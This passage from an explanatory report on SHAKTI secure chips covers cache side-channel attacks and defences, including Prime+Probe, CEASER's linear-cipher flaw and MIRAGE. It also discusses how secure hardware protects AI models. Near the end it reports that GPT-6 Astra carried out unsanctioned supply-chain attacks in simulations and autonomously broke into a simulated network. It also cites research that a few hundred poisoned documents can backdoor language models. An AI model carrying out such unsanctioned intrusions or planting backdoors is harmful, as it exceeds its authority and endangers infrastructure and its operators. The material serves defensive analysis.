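### Karna: changing the gates instead

Karna, a 2019 tool by Patanjali SLPSK, Prasanna Karthik Vairam, Rebeiro and Kamakoti, works on the chip's layout, which PLAN doesn't examine. Chip factories offer several versions of each logic gate, which do the same job but differ in size, speed and power use. Karna reduces leakage by choosing different versions, without adding any logic.

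*Gate-Level Side-Channel Leakage Assessment with Architecture Correlation Analysis* (Kiaei, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reports that Karna divides a chip's layout into a grid, with about 150 logic cells in each square. Commercial software estimates the power use of each square, and a statistical test checks whether that power use depends on the data being processed. Where it does, Karna replaces each gate with its next lower-power version, if there is one the design can accept. It then repeats the test, keeping the design within its limits for speed, area and power.

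Buhan and colleagues report results for three encryption circuits at 28 nanometres. Of the two small ciphers, PRESENT needed one round of changes and Simon needed three. The original AES circuit revealed a correct key byte after about 2,000 traces, while the optimised one revealed nothing after 100,000. Karna did not slow the circuits or add gates. The gates took up 20% more area, but they expanded into empty space around them, so the chip didn't have to grow.

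These traces came from simulations, so they are not comparable with PARAM's. Simulated traces contain no noise, which helps the attacker, but they can also miss effects such as interference between neighbouring wires. A fabricated chip would be a better test.

Kiaei and colleagues later supported Karna's main assumption by ranking individual gates in several designs and finding that a minority caused most of the leakage. Their method is also more precise than Karna, which gives all the cells in a square the same score.

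### Learning secrets from a shared cache

Power analysis usually requires access to the device, but a cache timing attack needs only a program on the same processor. The cores of a processor often share a large last-level cache, which is divided into small groups of slots called sets. Part of each memory address determines which set the data goes into. Reading data from the cache is much faster than fetching it from main memory.

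In an attack called Prime+Probe, the attacker fills one cache set with their own data, waits while the victim runs, and then reads the data again. If a read is slow, the victim has probably used the same set and pushed the attacker's data out. In the AES example, the victim's table look-ups depend on *p* ⊕ *k*, so the sets it used give clues about the key. To fill a cache set, the attacker first needs an eviction set, a group of addresses that all map to the same cache set as the victim's data.

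Menon lists two defences, which are dividing the cache between programs and randomising where addresses go in it. To randomise, the processor encrypts each address before using it to choose a set. It also changes the encryption key from time to time, which should stop existing eviction sets from working. CEASER, which Moinuddin Qureshi published in 2018, does this with a fast cipher and moves data to its new places gradually, so the cache doesn't have to stop. Qureshi claimed it could withstand more than 100 years of attack and slowed programs by only 1%.

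In the slides, Menon proposed borrowing CEASER's gradual remapping for SHAKTI. Menon listed PRINCE, a stronger cipher than CEASER's, as an option and did not commit the group to using CEASER's. Two days before the workshop began, some of Menon's colleagues had submitted a paper attacking CEASER's cipher.

### What Brutus showed

Bodduna, Ganesan and colleagues, in *Brutus*, published in January 2020 with Kamakoti and Rebeiro among the authors, showed that changing the key does not separate addresses that collide. CEASER's cipher uses only linear operations, so each output bit is an exclusive-or of certain address bits and certain key bits:

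output = C(address) ⊕ D(key)

If the attacker's address *a* and the victim's address *v* go to the same set, then for every bit that selects the set,

C(*a*) ⊕ D(key) = C(*v*) ⊕ D(key), and therefore C(*a*) = C(*v*).

The key cancels out. In the paper's four-bit example, the last two output bits choose the set:

| Key | Address 0000 becomes | Address 1110 becomes | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1101 | 0011 | 0111 | 11 for both |
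| 0011 | 1000 | 1100 | 00 for both |

The new key moves both addresses to the same set. Once an attacker has worked out which address bits can be flipped without changing the set, they can also build an eviction set for any address almost immediately. Using two different ciphers during remapping doesn't help much, because the attacker can prepare an eviction set for each.

Bodduna and colleagues found that PRINCE, which includes non-linear operations, did not have this flaw. But on Intel's 22-nanometre process it took 7.5 times as long as CEASER's cipher and used 22 times as many cells. They called such overheads unacceptable in fast processors. Those figures are for the cipher alone, however, and in their simulations memory-intensive programs slowed down by only 3.2% on average.

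PARAM shares three authors with Brutus, and its scrambler is also linear, apart from fixed constants. Until the scrambler's key changes, each scrambled bit is therefore a fixed combination of data bits, possibly inverted. An attacker who knew the design could predict that combination for each guess at the AES key and look for a correlation of either sign in the traces. Arsath K F and colleagues do not report trying this, so their test with a million traces may overstate PARAM's resistance to an attacker who has read the paper. Changing the scrambler's key often would make the attack harder.

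### Where the dispute stands

Qureshi does not appear to have published a direct rebuttal. The closest thing to a reply is *MIRAGE* (Saileshwar and Qureshi, 2020), which presents a new design and lists Brutus among its references. Saileshwar and Qureshi agree that CEASER fails but give a different reason, that newer algorithms can find eviction sets before its key changes. MIRAGE uses the full 12-round PRINCE cipher, and they note that a cryptographic function protects against shortcuts that exploit a weak function.

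MIRAGE also makes eviction sets useless. It removes a random item from anywhere in the cache when new data arrives, so losing an item doesn't reveal which address the victim used. Saileshwar and Qureshi calculate that an exception to this random removal would occur about once in 10^17 years. In their simulations, MIRAGE slowed programs by 2%.

CEASER-S, Qureshi's 2019 successor to CEASER, divides the cache into parts with separate mappings. Bodduna and colleagues say it reuses CEASER's linear cipher. Song, Li and colleagues also dispute its security in *Randomized Last-Level Caches Are Still Vulnerable to Cache Side-Channel Attacks*.

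Hardware tests give a better idea of how stronger ciphers affect performance. In *Randomized Caches in Hardware*, Wang, Kosak and colleagues (2026) built CEASER-S, MIRAGE and two other designs into a RISC-V processor on an FPGA. The PRINCE cipher, split into three pipeline stages, could run faster than the rest of the processor, so it did not limit the clock speed. MIRAGE's other circuits reduced the clock speed by 35% at first. After a redesign, the reduction was no more than 10% in any of the affected processors. The extra delay in reaching the cache also reduced the work done per cycle, by up to 5% on a standard benchmark suite and 11% on graph-processing programs. A strong cipher is therefore more practical than Brutus suggested, but randomisation slows the processor more than early simulations predicted.

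Even MIRAGE doesn't hide how much of the cache a victim uses, which can be enough to identify the website someone is visiting. Researchers disagree about whether this also exposes AES keys. In *Addendum* (2025), Chakraborty, Mishra and colleagues defend research that reported recovering a key, while *Yet Another Mirage of Breaking MIRAGE* (2025) challenges that result. Both sides accept that some information leaks. Chakraborty and colleagues, who include the chip inspector Debdeep Mukhopadhyay, consider it an open problem to design an efficient randomised cache that resists both kinds of attack. Saileshwar and Qureshi knew of only one effective defence against occupancy attacks, which was to give each program a fixed share of the cache.

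## What secure chips can and cannot do for AI

An AI model is largely a file of numbers, called weights, which software combines with incoming data to produce an answer. A secure chip can protect that file and that software much as it protects other files and programs. Kamakoti has talked about AI, chips and attacks on infrastructure for years, but mostly on separate occasions.

### What Kamakoti has said

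Kamakoti chaired a task force on AI that the Indian government set up on 24 August 2017. The government approved the task force's report in March 2018, and the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, dates its release to 21 March. In *Accelerating India's Economic Transformation*, Kamakoti (2018) summarised the report for an audience in Shimla.

According to his slides, the report called for AI with "explainable behavior", "engineered for safety and security", whose performance and learning "must be auditable". It also listed AI as a way to counter cyberattacks. He does not propose secure processors in the slides to meet these requirements. Datta (2018) complained in *V Kamakoti committee on Artificial Intelligence only skims the surface* that the report did not cover national security or AI ethics in enough depth.

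One slide does connect AI with small chips. Kamakoti argued that phones, wearables and other connected devices need their own AI, called edge AI, because sending data to the cloud can be too slow, use too much energy or expose private information.

In a later project report, *Secure SHAKTI Microprocessor* (2021), Kamakoti attributed the demand for new processors to large cyber-physical systems, such as smart cities and smart grids, in which computers monitor or control physical equipment. He wanted security at the "lowest microarchitectural level to establish a perfect root of trust". "Perfect" is too strong, because a root of trust still depends on the design tools and the foundry. The following year he listed "edge Artificial Intelligence implementations" among the project's research topics but described none.

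Kamakoti connected chips with AI more directly in Analytics India Magazine's *The SHAKTI-Man of India*. The interview probably dates from around the start of 2024, since it refers to Google's chatbot as Bard, a name Google dropped that February. He said India needs hardware that supports building AI models, and the magazine presents this as his reason for taking on SHAKTI. His 2022 report instead traces SHAKTI to a 2012 speech by former president A. P. J. Abdul Kalam and does not mention AI as a motive.

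In the same interview, he compared large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, to "faithful kids" who, given relevant data, "will do exactly what you want them to". He was arguing for better data in Indian languages, and he was right that a model depends on its data. But newer models are less obedient than the comparison suggests. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

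Kamakoti's more recent remarks are about cybersecurity in general. At the launch of CyStar, an IIT Madras centre whose subjects include security for AI models, he warned of "targeted sector-wise attacks on critical infrastructure", according to DT Next. When IIT Madras announced a cybersecurity degree with IIT Kanpur on 3 July 2026, he called cybersecurity "fundamental to India's technological sovereignty and national security" (IIT Madras, 2026). He also chairs the institute's Centre for Responsible AI.

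He does not claim in any of these statements that a secure chip makes an AI system trustworthy. Other people come closer to saying so. Carnegie India's *Cyber Securing AI Infrastructure* (2025), an event announcement, warns that adding AI to critical infrastructure exposes it to supply-chain attacks and poisoned data. Mukhopadhyay, the chip inspector at IIT Kharagpur, told NDTV in December 2025 that "everything starts with trustworthy hardware", though this is a claim only about the first step. He was discussing the Adani Group's plans for a large AI data centre.

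### Using AI to detect malware

Kamakoti has also worked on the task force's idea of using AI against cyberattacks. He and Rebeiro co-wrote *RaDaR* (Karapoola, Singh and colleagues, 2022), which released a dataset for training AI to recognise malware as it runs. Malware often behaves differently in an isolated laboratory, so the team ran more than 10,000 samples of Windows malware on real machines connected to the internet. The team recorded network traffic, each program's requests to the operating system, and processor events such as cache misses.

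The same four researchers then built a malware detector called *SUNDEW* (Karapoola, Singh and colleagues, 2022). They had observed that different kinds of malware leave their clearest traces in different places. For instance, a program that secretly mines cryptocurrency keeps the processor busy, while one that steals files has to send them over the network. SUNDEW therefore uses a separate predictor for each class of malware, with the data source and features that suit that class. The predictors can disagree, so SUNDEW weighs their results by how dangerous each class is, how noisy each data source is and what analysts already know about the malware. IIT Madras lists a journal version from January 2025.

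In the 2022 version, the team tested SUNDEW on more than 10,000 samples from eight classes. Its average F1 score was 0.93, and it slowed the computer by about 1.5%. The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of malware that the detector catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 0.93 is good, but false alarms could still be a problem in everyday use. Suppose a detector has a precision and recall of 0.93 in a test where half the programs are malicious. It wrongly flags about 7% of harmless programs. On a computer where only one program in 1,000 is malicious, it would raise about 75 false alarms for every correct one. These numbers are illustrative, not SUNDEW's error rates, but the same problem affects any detector when malware is rare.

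A detector trained on Windows malware would probably also miss an attack on a small industrial controller, which runs different software. SUNDEW uses AI to protect a computer, but a power company that installs an AI controller has to protect the AI itself.

### An AI controller in a substation

An electricity substation changes the voltage of the power passing through it and can cut off faulty lines. A power company might install a small computer there to read currents, voltages and transformer temperatures, and a neural network on it would predict overloads and could open circuit breakers. In this example, the computer's SHAKTI chip has secure boot, fat pointers, compartments and PARAM's scrambling, although nobody appears to have manufactured a chip with all four. The table shows how much each kind of protection would help with five possible failures.

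| Failure | Secure boot | Memory protection | Leakage resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the model file | Yes, if it checks that file | Partly | No |
| Someone steals the weights | Only indirectly | Yes, if the thief uses a memory bug | Partly |
| The surrounding software has a memory bug | No | Yes, in most cases | No |
| Someone poisons the training data | No | No | No |
| An intact model makes a wrong decision | No | No | No |

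SHAKTI's secure boot checks software only up to the operating system's kernel. To protect the AI model too, the developer would have to sign the model file and make the kernel check the signature before loading the file. The kernel would also need to check the version number, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall an old model that has a known weakness but still carries a valid signature.

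These checks happen at start-up, and a substation controller may then run for months. *RADAR*, which is unrelated to the malware dataset, addresses attacks that ruin a neural network's accuracy by flipping very few bits in memory. For example, an 8-bit weight of 5 is 00000101 in binary, and flipping the first bit turns it into −123. Physical memory protection can stop ordinary software from overwriting the weights, but neither it nor fat pointers would detect an attacker who disturbs the memory chip itself. RADAR's defence divides the weights into groups, computes a two-bit signature for each group and checks the signatures while the model runs. A two-bit signature has only four possible values, so some changes will leave it the same.

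A thief could steal a model's weights in several ways. Fat pointers would block many memory bugs that let an outsider read the weights, but someone who removes the storage chip could still copy them unless the developer had encrypted them. Secure boot helps only by keeping out altered software that would leak the weights.

A thief could also measure the chip's power use. The network multiplies its weights by sensor readings, so an attacker who knows the readings can guess an 8-bit weight in much the same way as a byte of an AES key. PARAM would probably help less here than it did with AES, because the multiplications happen in its arithmetic unit, which still works on unscrambled data. An attacker who can send the controller many inputs and see its outputs may also be able to train a rough copy without reading any weights.

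Memory protection is most useful against bugs in the software around the model. If the code that reads sensor messages has a buffer overflow and runs on an ordinary chip, an attacker could send an overlong message, take over the program and open the breakers. Fat pointers would stop the overflow with an exception, and compartments would prevent the message-reading code from accessing the breaker controls.

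But an exception also interrupts the program. An attacker could stop the controller from working by repeatedly sending the same message, so the substation needs a safe way to operate without it. The developer would also have to compile the neural-network library with the pointer checks, and the overhead could exceed the 13% that Das and colleagues measured on small programs. A neural network spends much of its time loading weights from memory, and each load would need a check.

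Poisoned training data gets past all of these defences because the damage happens before the model reaches the chip. An attacker might add false records to the training data so that the network treats a dangerous pattern of currents as normal. The developer signs the finished model without knowing about the change, and secure boot accepts it. Like a hardware Trojan, the model can pass every ordinary test and fail only when that pattern appears.

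This attack may also need less effort than researchers once thought. In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of several sizes. That number doesn't apply to a substation's network, which would be much smaller and would learn from sensor records. Secure chips in the sensors could help a little by signing each reading, which would make the records harder to alter later. But they could not stop someone from causing false readings, for example by heating a temperature sensor with a lamp.

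The fifth failure can happen without an attacker. During a heatwave worse than any in its training data, the network might wrongly predict that a transformer is about to fail and disconnect it. The load would then move to neighbouring transformers and could overload them. The chip would have loaded the right model and carried out every instruction correctly. The task force's demands for explainable behaviour and auditable performance address this problem better than any of SHAKTI's protections.

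A secure chip can still limit the damage. Engineers could write a simple rule, such as never letting the controller disconnect two transformers at once, and put it in a separate compartment that every breaker command has to pass through. An attacker who took over the code around the network still could not bypass the rule. Engineers would have to choose a rule that is right even in a heatwave, because the hardware would only enforce it.

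### Where the large models run

The largest AI models run in data centres on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. NDTV counted $46.5 billion in planned investments in India by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and reported that all of it would depend on imported chips. Kamakoti's worry about hidden functions in imported processors also applies to these chips, but a SHAKTI processor cannot replace them.

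By a rough estimate, Mindgrove's 700-megahertz chip would take more than two minutes to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word, using a language model with 100 billion weights. This generously assumes that the chip does one multiplication and one addition per cycle and never waits for memory. The model needs about one such step per weight for each token. Under the same assumptions, a network with 100,000 weights, which might be enough to spot unusual sensor readings, would take only about 0.14 milliseconds per answer.

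So the objection is right about large models, but it doesn't rule out SHAKTI for the substation. The controller needs a small network and a chip the power company can inspect, and an older manufacturing process is good enough for both. Kamakoti described this kind of device in 2018, when he contrasted small devices with AlphaGo, the Go-playing system whose 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips drew about 300,000 watts.

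The two kinds of system may be combined. A power company could have the controller send its readings to a large model in a data centre and carry out the model's recommendations. The secure chip could then protect the connection and apply the engineers' rule to each command, but the model making the decisions would run on an imported accelerator. A SHAKTI core could also serve inside the data centre as a small security chip that checks each server's software at start-up, but it could not detect a Trojan inside the accelerator.

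### AI systems that find flaws unaided

AI has also become a reason to want secure hardware, even for devices that don't run AI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. As recently as April 2026, AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

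*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The conditions favoured the attackers because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was actively defending the network.

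Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a test of whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top "elite" category.

Goswamy (2026), in *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India’s Cyberspace*, reports that India has disclosed its first cyber incident carried out by an AI agent instead of a person. That summer the government had held ten cybersecurity exercises for 345 organisations, including some in the power sector, according to *India Steps Up Cyber Defence Against AI-Enabled Threats* (2026). The electronics ministry warned that AI allows "faster exploitation of vulnerabilities".

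None of these sources tested SHAKTI, so applying their findings to it is an inference. Software makers usually fix flaws one at a time, after someone has found them. That becomes harder to sustain when a model can search for flaws at any hour for a few hundred dollars, especially in a substation, where installing an update may mean taking equipment out of service. Hardware that checks every pointer can block a buffer overflow that nobody has discovered yet, so cheap AI attacks make this protection more valuable.

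How much more valuable fat pointers become depends on how attackers get in. Someone who breaks into a company network may use a stolen password or a badly configured account, and fat pointers protect against neither. AI may also make it easier to rewrite old C code in memory-safe languages, which Das and colleagues considered infeasible in 2019. If so, fewer programs would need fat pointers.

Attackers can also use AI to look for gaps in the hardware protections. SHAKTI's code is public, and the published Shakti-MS check had weaknesses that a careful reader could find, such as the unprotected `bound` field. Unlike a software flaw, which can be patched, a flaw in a finished chip's circuits may remain until someone replaces the chip. Designers would therefore benefit from running the same AI models on their code before manufacture. With an open design, outside researchers can do this too.
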